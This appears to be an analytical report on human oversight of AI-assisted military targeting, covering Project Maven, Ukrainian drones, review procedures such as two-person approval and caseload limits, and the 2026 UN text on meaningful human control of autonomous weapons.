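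There is little official information about the school strike in Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, said the findings showed a violation of the laws of war rather than a blameless mistake. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor published its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

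Wider casualty figures are even less informative about Maven. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a count by HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States, of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. That count does not separate strikes on targets Maven proposed from other strikes, and there is no comparable campaign without the software.

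### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack

Many Ukrainian attack drones carry a camera and a small computer that can take over near the end of a flight. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers towards it. Ukraine adopted this because Russian jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link as a drone descends. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the research institute CSIS, puts the success rate of ordinary piloted drones at 10 to 20 per cent and of drones with this guidance at 70 to 80 per cent. These figures may be too high, because both the makers and the wartime users of the technology have reasons to praise it.

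A person still chooses the target, so under the Pentagon's definitions this is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon than an autonomous one. But once the link is lost, nobody can stop the attack. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time, soldiers beside a vehicle may raise their hands, or the software may lose the vehicle behind smoke and lock on to a nearby car, and the pilot would not see either happen.

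An artillery crew also cannot stop a shell after firing it, and usually sees much less of its target beforehand. The drone's operator has more chance to form a doubt than the artillery crew, but less than an operator whose video and control link works to the end. The drone's operator therefore has to resolve any doubt before handing over control, when the target is still small on the screen.

In 2023 the developer of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist that the drone had carried out some attacks without a human choosing the target. Independent investigators have not published a case showing what target such a drone chose or whether the choice was correct.

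### What goes unrecorded

Nearly all of the well-documented cases are disasters, because disasters lead to inquiries. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of two other airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Such cases can show how human review fails, but not how often it works. If supervisors stopped nine out of ten false engagements, inquiries would examine only the tenth and find a supervisor who had failed. They would find the same if supervisors never stopped any.

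There is evidence of some successes. Hawley mentions "close calls" in 1991 in which Patriot nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but only as anecdotes. Officials recorded the correct judgements on the Sides because another ship had killed 290 people. If Rogers had believed the officer who suggested the aircraft was commercial, the flight would have landed in Dubai and there would have been no inquiry into why he held his fire.

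Mistaken decisions not to fire are also hard to count. A supervisor who spares a real rocket launcher may never learn what it was, and the people it later kills are recorded as victims of the enemy. These mistakes come to light mainly when the threat hits the side that held fire, as happened to the Stark. As a result, wrongful attacks look like the larger problem in some records and failures to fire in others, depending on whose deaths the investigators are counting.

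Investigators also choose how far back to trace an accident's causes. Ding argues that military boards, usually staffed by officers who operate such systems, tend to avoid questions about design and procurement. He tested his explanation on accidents that others usually blame on complex software or poor training. That is a demanding test, but a handful of cases cannot show how often design is the main cause.

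Several witnesses sincerely reported that the airliner had descended, and investigators needed the data tapes from the Vincennes to learn that it had not. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers had called up on their own displays, so nobody can say whether Rogers ever had the airliner's true altitude in front of him.

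## Procedures that let a doubt stop an attack

When an officer on the Vincennes said "possible COMAIR", the captain raised a hand, but nobody followed up on the remark. A procedure can require a follow-up by stating who may stop an attack, who must investigate a doubt, and what the unit does during the investigation. Most of the evidence about such rules comes from airlines, airports, hospitals and nuclear missile crews, because few researchers have tested them on targeting teams.

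### Holding fire while people and machine disagree

Under one possible rule, the unit holds fire whenever the supervisor's answer differs from the machine's, until someone resolves the difference. In the truck example with the less accurate machine, this would delay 24 of the 40 mistaken attacks and 28.5 of the 190 attacks on real launchers. If a new picture confirms that the truck is a launcher, the unit has lost only time. If nobody resolves the doubt, the hold should end without an attack. When a missile is seconds away, however, the default has to be to fire, as the comparison of approval and veto showed.

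The United States loosened its default in Somalia shortly before Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer required near certainty. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US strikes in Somalia before and after the software arrived. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. The looser rule, the software and changes in the fighting may all have contributed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so these figures cannot show how many lives the stricter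 rule had saved.

Airlines' written policies require a crew to "go around", or break off the landing and climb away, if the aircraft is still too fast or badly lined up below a set height. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that crews do this in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Their project surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 managers. The pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and the managers were largely disengaged from the problem. Going around also has risks, since crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one case in ten.

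A targeting rule could fail in the same way, because more than half of the attacks it held up in the truck example would have been on launchers. Supervisors who notice this may stop recording their doubts. Commanders would need to check how often a recorded doubt leads to a hold.

### One person to stop, two to approve

Under an asymmetric rule, any one person can stop an attack but two must approve it. Armed forces already let one person stop some attacks. When aircraft attack close to friendly troops, anyone taking part can end the attack by calling "abort" three times, according to the military aviation site Fighter Sweep. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* likewise allows anyone who sees an unsafe act to call a cease-fire.

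A stop call has to take effect before anyone debates it. In 2007 an Embraer airliner was landing in snow with the first officer at the controls. At 80 feet the captain could not see the end of the runway and called for a go-around. Although the captain outranked him, the first officer treated the call as an opinion to weigh against his own. He replied that he could see the end of the runway and carried on, and the aircraft ran off it. The US aviation regulator then recommended that either pilot may call a go-around and that the pilot flying must respond by climbing away immediately. The European regulator, EASA, supported this recommendation in its 2010 bulletin *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response*.

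In the truck example, one supervisor with a separate camera approves attacks on 16 of the 40 wrongly flagged vehicles and about 161 of the 190 launchers. If two supervisors must both approve and their errors are independent, those numbers fall to 6.4 and about 137. The second approval prevents 9.6 false engagements but also spares about 24 launchers, which is worthwhile if a false engagement is nine times as bad as missing a launcher.

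In practice, the errors of two people who never speak to each other are still related, because some vehicles are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, uses a formula from research on software faults that applies here too:

P(both miss) = (average miss rate A × average miss rate B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both supervisors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of the easier half of the wrongly flagged vehicles and 70 per cent of the harder half. Each still misses 40 per cent on average, but both miss (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 25 per cent, instead of the 16 per cent expected if their errors were independent. This raises the number of false engagements from 6.4 to 10. Seeing a colleague's approval before deciding makes a supervisor even less independent, so each should answer before seeing the other's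 answer.

Nuclear weapons have the best-known two-person rules. The U.S. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent a lone person from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. Both people must know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly, so an untrained witness does not count as the second person. At Delta One, a former launch centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys. A launch also needed a vote from outside the site. A targeting unit could copy this outside vote by requiring the second approval to come from someone in another room, under a different superior.

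The nuclear rules, however, do not let one crew stop a launch. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, a launch needs votes from two crews, but several launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The rules are meant to ensure that crews launch when, and only when, the president orders it. They do not require crews to judge whether the target is right. Two people can also neglect a rule together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two occasions when missile officers left the blast door open while one of them slept, which the safety rules forbid.

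### A source that does not share the machine's sensors

Two people looking at the same outdated map will probably both approve the target. The planners of the Minab strike relied on old information, yet online listings identified the building as a school, according to a TechYes account of Manson's reporting, so an ordinary web search would have been a separate source.

A procedure could require at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the machine's sensors or databases. This is hard to check in a system like Maven, which combined 179 feeds in 2024 and has grown significantly since, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS. Several reports that seem to confirm one another may all repeat one old database entry, so the screen should show where each report came from and when.

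The supervisor can ask whether the other report would have been different if the machine were wrong. The same classifier might well make the same mistake on a second satellite picture, but a patrol that has seen the truck up close probably would not. Buying the second system from another company does not guarantee independence because, as Ghanem points out, competing companies may train their models on the same data.

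### A named officer, and protection for people who stop an attack

The analyst's note about the Minab site never reached the people who planned the strike. An escalation rule would name an officer on every shift who must answer each doubt in writing. The officer would have to drop the target, order another check or explain why the attack may continue, and should not also be responsible for meeting the day's target numbers. The US process that Defense One (2026) describes already includes a lawyer who tells the commander about the consequences of possible strikes, but the lawyer can advise only on doubts that someone reports.

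Doubts about the software also need to reach its developers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. During a war, the officer should be able to switch off the software's labels in that weather until the developers have fixed the problem.

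Naming an officer will not help if junior staff are reluctant to speak up. Airlines address this with crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and to question one another's decisions. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. But O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, found no good evidence that the training had affected the accident rate in US naval aviation. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* includes a study of similar training in a children's cardiac unit. Staff said afterwards that they would be more likely to raise concerns with the leader of a resuscitation, but the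 study did not measure whether they did.

There is even less direct evidence for protecting people who refuse to continue. IFALPA's *Go-Around, Missed Approach, and Balked Landings*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, leaves the final decision to the captain but says any crew member should feel free to call a go-around. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers follow up every unstable approach that ended in a landing, without punishing the crew. Crews then have to explain why they continued. An army could do the same by reviewing every strike that went ahead despite a recorded doubt.

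The protection has to cover honest doubts that turn out to be wrong, because nobody knows at the time which ones those are. This is harder for an army than for an airline. A needless go-around usually wastes some fuel and a few minutes, but a launcher wrongly spared may kill people that evening, and the commander will be tempted to blame whoever stopped the attack.

### How many targets one person can review

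Suppose, with invented numbers, that software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each should get 20 minutes of review. The reviews would take about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Requiring two separate approvals would raise this to 84.

| Reviewers | Time per target if they review all 1,000 | Targets reviewed if each gets 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 120 |
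| 10 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 240 |
| 20 | 9 minutes 36 seconds | 480 |
| 42 | About 20 minutes | All 1,000 |

A commander with five reviewers can have 1,000 hurried reviews per shift or 120 proper ones. A caseload limit settles this choice in advance by allowing each reviewer at most 24 targets per shift. The unit may not attack any other target until it has been reviewed. The limit could vary with the target, since a tank alone in a desert may need five minutes of review and a building with unknown occupants may need an hour.

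US forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the war with Iran, according to The National. At 500 strikes a day, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 21 people, which a military of that size could easily provide. More would be needed in practice, because reviewers must also examine the targets they reject. The army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would require 333 reviewers working at once, at 20 minutes per decision, far more than the 20 or so people in the targeting cell.

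### When almost nobody overrides the machine

An army cannot audit its reviewers just by counting how often they override the software. If they reject only 5 targets in 1,000, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving targets without properly checking them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a 2026 paper on AI systems, uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control while weakening it.

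Let e be the share of nominated targets that are wrong. Reviewers reject a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, so the override rate r is

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f, which gives e = (r − f) / (h − f)

Suppose reviewers override 0.5 per cent of the machine's targets and wrongly reject 0.1 per cent of the correct ones. If they catch 90 per cent of the machine's errors, about 4 targets in every 1,000 are wrong and fewer than one of those gets through. If they catch only 10 per cent, about 40 in every 1,000 are wrong and 36 get through. The override rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor also needs to know what share of the machine's errors reviewers catch and what share of correct targets they wrongly reject.

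The army can measure both by mixing test pictures into the normal queue. These show vehicles it has already identified, including farm trucks falsely labelled "launcher". Twenty such trucks are enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the false labels from those who catch 10 per cent, but distinguishing 90 from 80 per cent takes a hundred or more.

Airports have long shown baggage screeners fake threats. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and tell the screeners whether they found them. At many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport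 where screeners found 88 per cent of the projected weapons.

They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the test images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray and 8 per cent of those with bags. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

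Targeting reviewers face a similar task, because errors by a good machine are also rare, but their tests would be harder to build. The army needs pictures of vehicles whose identity it knows, and reports after a strike are often unreliable. Engineers must also make sure that a mistaken approval of a test case can never reach a weapon. A reviewer who suspects that a real case is a test may take it less seriously. Test cases work best for identification, since experts may disagree about whether an attack would be proportionate.

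The choice of test cases matters too. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses a system's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. If reviewers miss 40 per cent of the farm trucks that the software mistook for launchers, but only 10 per cent of trucks that an instructor chose, the ratio is 4. The reviewers are then prone to the same mistakes as the software, and a test using only the instructor's trucks would make them look much better than they are.

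Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor way to measure their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper about checking the work of AI agents that use computers, participants with a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### When there is no time

All these procedures take time, and an enemy can attack faster than people can review targets. If 40 drones reach a ship within four minutes, one operator has an average of six seconds to review each. Speed is also useful in offence. US officials described in Klare's account see Maven's pace as an advantage because it lets US forces keep disabling Iranian weapons and prevents Iran from rebuilding them.

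The objection is very strong for the drones but much weaker for a building, which will still be there in 20 minutes. Commanders may want to hit many buildings at once to achieve surprise, but they can review those targets before the war begins. Defense One saw the strike on the school as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps involved. The U.S. Air Force allows breaches of its two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and specifies that war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. A targeting rule could likewise waive the second approval when an object is about to strike, but not because the workload is heavy.

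When there is no time for judgement during an attack, the commander can exercise it before switching a ship's gun to automatic, by limiting what the gun may attack, where, for how long and how many times. States have discussed limits of this kind in the UN talks. Suppose four harmless aircraft an hour enter the gun's area and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for missiles. The chance of at least one false engagement is about 2 per cent over half an hour and about 62 per cent over a full day. A smaller area or a narrower definition of a missile lowers the risk further, and a broad definition was one reason a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado.

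Limiting the number of engagements keeps an error from repeating unnoticed. After three shots, for example, the gun could require approval again. In a real mass attack, this limit might stop the gun when it is needed most, so the commander has to set it with the expected attack in mind and be able to renew approval quickly. The crew can also keep the one-person stop rule, because calling "abort" takes only a second.

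Limits set in advance may not resolve doubts raised by unforeseen events, such as enemy soldiers surrendering after the weapon starts searching or an ambulance driving into the area. A proportionate attack can become disproportionate as civilians arrive. Fog may create conditions in which the software was never tested, although a sensor could detect the fog and switch the weapon off. The limits may also be based on the same bad information as the choice of target. For example, an approved area drawn from the old map of Minab would have included the school.

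These doubts seldom arise when a gun at sea fires at incoming missiles, so limits set in advance are mostly enough there. In a town, people may surrender or walk into the area at any time. A commander considering an autonomous weapon there should either have someone who can see what is happening and stop the attack, or use a different weapon.

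## Meaningful human control and the United Nations text

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons, under which people must have enough understanding, time and power to make a real decision about the use of force. Campaigners introduced the term in 2013. On 4 September 2026, an expert group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed on a text about the human role in autonomous weapons. The text is weaker than the campaigners' standard and offers little guidance to a supervisor who doubts a machine's result.

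### Information, action and accountability

The term comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy towards "killer robots", which called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. In a briefing for diplomats that November, Article 36 divided the standard into three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack need information about the target area, why the system selected the target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

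In the truck case, the supervisor has a label and a confidence score of 94 per cent, but lacks adequate information until the screen also shows the evidence behind the label. The requirement for a positive action seems to rule out on-the-loop supervision, in which the supervisor can only veto.

Whether a ship's gun meets the standard depends on what counts as an individual attack. If every engagement is a separate attack, a gun in automatic mode violates the standard each time it fires. If half an hour of defence is one attack, the commander's decision to switch the gun on is the positive action the standard requires.

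A supervisor can meet all three requirements by seeing the evidence, pressing the button and answering for the result, yet still fire on a truck that is probably a farm vehicle. Article 36's standard ensures that a person makes the decision, but only the legal rules on doubt limit what that person may decide. In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people must be able to intervene in time. These additions would help the supervisor more, because software working from an untested camera angle is unpredictable, however people interpret the tubes.

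### Whether reasons can change the attack

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, developed a more theoretical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control what they do when their actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions:

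- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to them, however many devices separate a person from the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

One test for tracking is whether the attack would stop if the truck were carrying irrigation pipes. It would stop if the supervisor's doubt led to a side-view image that showed the pipes, but not if the supervisor approved everything or the commander never saw the doubt. On the reported facts, the Minab strike failed this test because the analyst's note never reached the planners.

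Tracking does not always require a person to be present. A machine that never mistook a farm truck for a launcher would respond to that difference better than a tired supervisor. But the same machine might not respond if a launcher's crew raised their hands in surrender. The system can then respond to the surrender only if a supervisor can see the crew and stop the attack. A supervisor's doubt therefore matters most when it concerns something the rest of the system cannot detect.

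Tracing is difficult when different people understand different parts of the system. An engineer may know how the classifier fails but never have seen the road the supervisor is watching, and the supervisor may not know that nobody has tested the classifier from that angle. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to get ready in 2003 had the authority but did not understand that the order would fire a missile. To satisfy the tracing condition, an army would have to teach supervisors when the software is likely to fail, or give the decision to someone who already knows.

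Neither condition sets a measurable minimum. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, as when a commander cares most about destroying launchers quickly and the supervisor cares most about the farmer.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies mainly on limits to the weapons themselves. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the others by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation. Since 2021 it has also called for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

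The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

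The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons aimed at objects to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank's status is much less likely to change than that of a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target during the journey but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

A rocket launcher is military by nature, so under these rules an autonomous weapon could search for one. Restricting targets to such objects would not resolve the supervisor's doubt about the truck, because the weapon might still mistake a farm truck for a launcher. The ban on targeting people also might not protect a crew surrendering beside a real launcher, since the weapon is aimed at the vehicle. In both cases, civilians and soldiers would depend for protection on the ICRC's other requirements, especially predictability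 and human supervision.

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the final week of talks, the ICRC argues that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It does not hold that someone must always control the weapon directly. On this view, a supervisor who notices an untested camera angle has a strong reason to stop, because nobody can now be confident about what the weapon will hit. A supervisor who only thinks the tubes look odd has a reason to check the target again, which the duty to verify already requires.

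### Whether the term is too vague

Critics say that "meaningful" is too vague to serve as a legal standard. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the term was widely supported partly because it was imprecise, which let states endorse it while meaning different things. Engineers cannot test a weapon against the word, and officers cannot use it to decide whether 72 seconds is enough time to review a target.

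Panama told the expert group that human control was neither new nor vague, because states had been discussing it in depth for over ten years. A long discussion does not make a term clear. A better defense is that the law of war already uses general terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" civilian harm, which armies turn into orders and training. The ICRC similarly defended the UN draft's lack of fixed limits on area and duration, because the details will vary from case to case. A general term can also exclude clear cases, since no serious definition of meaningful control would include approving every strike by reflex.

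This reply shows the term has some content, but a supervisor still needs a more specific rule, such as a minimum review time. Diplomats had to decide how much of that detail to write into the UN text. They had also largely replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", although that phrase was a main subject of debate in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event in September 2026 whose title refers to the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

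### How states agreed on the text

The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In 2023 its members asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to list points for a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and spent three years revising a draft known as the rolling text.

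On the last day he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while the official date stays the same. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week, therefore dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

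The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the expert group's December draft, not a treaty, and it covers only some of the systems that supervisors use. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Maven, Lavender and Gospel fall outside this description because they only recommend targets. If Maven marks the truck and an officer must approve the strike, the draft's rules on human control do not apply.

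According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said shortly before adoption that the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. Anduril's Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, could therefore be covered even when an operator approves every strike.

He also distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon chooses, and a specific group that the attackers have already identified, such as a particular military formation. A weapon sent against such a group may fall outside the text. The distinction could affect the drone swarm described earlier, because once the tanks scatter, the swarm may no longer be attacking the group that the brigade chose.

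### The clauses on human control

Paragraph 36 of the draft that states took into the final week required human control and set out measures to implement it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists the paragraph's main parts. Then In den Bosch split the material into several paragraphs and revised it again. The table compares the December draft with later changes that he, Human Rights Watch and national delegates described.

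| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Chain of command | A human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Reference to ethics removed |
| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements left out of a revision in the final week; several delegations asked for its return |
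| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly change them without human intervention | Absent from the adopted report, according to France |
| Deactivation | People can switch the weapon off in time, or it can disable or destroy itself | Still in the draft in the final week |

The new word order in the basic requirement was deliberate. Israel argued that "human judgment and control", read as one idea, could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. It said people might exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an armed force may need. A software boundary that a weapon cannot cross would be another kind of control. Portugal had argued earlier that day that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human"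 to apply to both nouns. The new order makes the Israeli and British readings easier to defend.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" settles whether people can exercise control before a weapon selects its target, a question in den Bosch put to states in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, a commander who sets a gun's limits and switches it on may have exercised control, even if nobody watches it afterwards. Bangladesh warned that this wording must not let the human role become "merely remote or procedural". Canada's reading offers some protection because people would judge how much control a particular situation needs. A street full of civilians would then require closer supervision than empty sea.

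The chain-of-command clause requires a person to assess the legal effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, but it does not require that person to see the truck. A legal adviser might approve the weapon's use against launchers on Monday, and the supervisor might notice the unequal tubes on Thursday. The clause makes someone responsible for the legal assessment but does not create a way for the supervisor's later doubt to reach them. Removing the reference to ethics matters when an attack may be lawful but a person still thinks it is wrong, as the soldiers in Afghanistan did when they refused to shoot the girl herding goats.

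The limits on use are clearer, but the ICRC pointed out that they contain no figures. A commander could therefore set a time limit of a full day for an automatic gun. As the earlier example showed, running the gun for a day carries a much higher risk of a false engagement than running it for half an hour. The ICRC wanted to restore two limits from earlier drafts, one on the number of engagements and one restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

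The clause on mission parameters covers a weapon that changes its own instructions, for example by learning during an operation to treat more kinds of vehicle as launchers. It seems to have disappeared very late. On the last day Türkiye still referred to it as paragraph 36(d), and said it should allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised. The following week France listed restrictions on such changes among the elements missing from the adopted report. Even the December wording would not have covered the Air Force's experimental recogniser, because its operators changed the sensor and the program could fail without changing any of its own parameters.

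Under the December wording, states could satisfy the deactivation clause with either a control that lets people stop the weapon or a mechanism that makes the weapon disable itself. Only the first lets a supervisor intervene when in doubt. For example, a timer that ends the mission after 30 minutes would not help a supervisor who sees a child approaching after 10 minutes.

States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Canada said they were neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to follow in full. The ICRC considered all of them a minimum but accepted that their details would vary. After adoption, the United States described them as measures that "can support" compliance with the law, and Brazil called them a baseline. The agreed wording therefore leaves open whether an army may omit some of them.

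### Automation bias and reliability

The December draft said states should take steps to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The fate of this provision is less clear than that of the clause on mission parameters. The United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript from 2 September, shows that delegates were still debating bias. The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed safeguards on bias in the revised draft. After adoption, Mexico said it would have preferred firmer provisions on preventing bias. Human Rights Watch did not list automation bias among the deletions. Some wording on bias may therefore have survived, but these accounts do not establish that it still covers automation bias, the tendency of supervisors to follow machines.

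Even the December wording did not specify what states should do. An army could claim to have complied by holding a one-hour lecture on automation bias, although the experiments described earlier better support hiding the machine's answer until the supervisor has responded. The same draft called for "understandable human-machine interfaces", but an easily understood display, such as "launcher, 94%", may still lead the supervisor to abandon a justified doubt.

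The removal of the reliability requirements is better documented. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains none of these terms. In den Bosch had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed legal terms, and had tried to keep them by adding definitions.

He also weakened a related provision in the 3 September draft. The earlier wording would have required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and effects. He thought this was difficult to guarantee, so the revision required only that the information be understandable. A clear manual might satisfy the new wording even if the supervisor had never read it, and that supervisor would be less able to recognise an untested camera angle.

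### When person and machine disagree

No clause in the December draft covers what to do when the supervisor and the machine disagree, and none of the changes that delegates described adds one. A proposal made during the final week would have partly filled this gap by requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". A supervisor who concluded that the truck was probably a farm vehicle would have had to be able to stop the weapon.

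Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted autonomy. It gave the example of an air defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to a rule for every weapon, but it does not apply to an attack on a parked truck. States could have required the capacity to intervene wherever feasible, as the law already requires feasible precautions.

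New Zealand raised a similar concern, which the ICRC shared. New Zealand wanted the text to cover acting on a legal judgement as well as making one. Otherwise, a state could assign someone to decide whether an attack is lawful but give them no way to prevent it. States could also have agreed to specify, before using a weapon, whether it will fire or hold when its supervisor objects or fails to respond. Each army would then have had to choose an answer, though it could have differed between the truck and the missile.

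### Türkiye's statement on existing law

Before the text was adopted, Türkiye put on record its interpretation that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text's formulations as settled customary law. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

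Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but its claim that the text creates no new obligations is hard to dispute, because the text itself is not binding. The ICRC agrees that the need to control a weapon's effects comes from existing law, but concludes that weak wording in Geneva does not release armies from their duty to be able to anticipate and limit what their weapons do. Türkiye's statement, by contrast, prevents others from using the new wording to demand more of Türkiye than it has already accepted.

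An earlier change to the draft shows that this question was open. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the December draft moved human judgement and control from the part on existing legal obligations to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A reader could have taken this to mean that human control was becoming a new duty. On Türkiye's reading, only the existing rules on verification and doubt protect a supervisor who has doubts about the truck.

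### The Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a Review Conference, held every few years to assess the treaty and decide on further work. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, says that most states favoured a binding agreement while countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from those two countries.

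Both had explained their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. The United States praised the agreed text but said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It suggested a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could have advantages under humanitarian law. It accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. Under that approach, a state could count a commander's decision to activate a weapon as sufficient control, whatever a supervisor later noticed.

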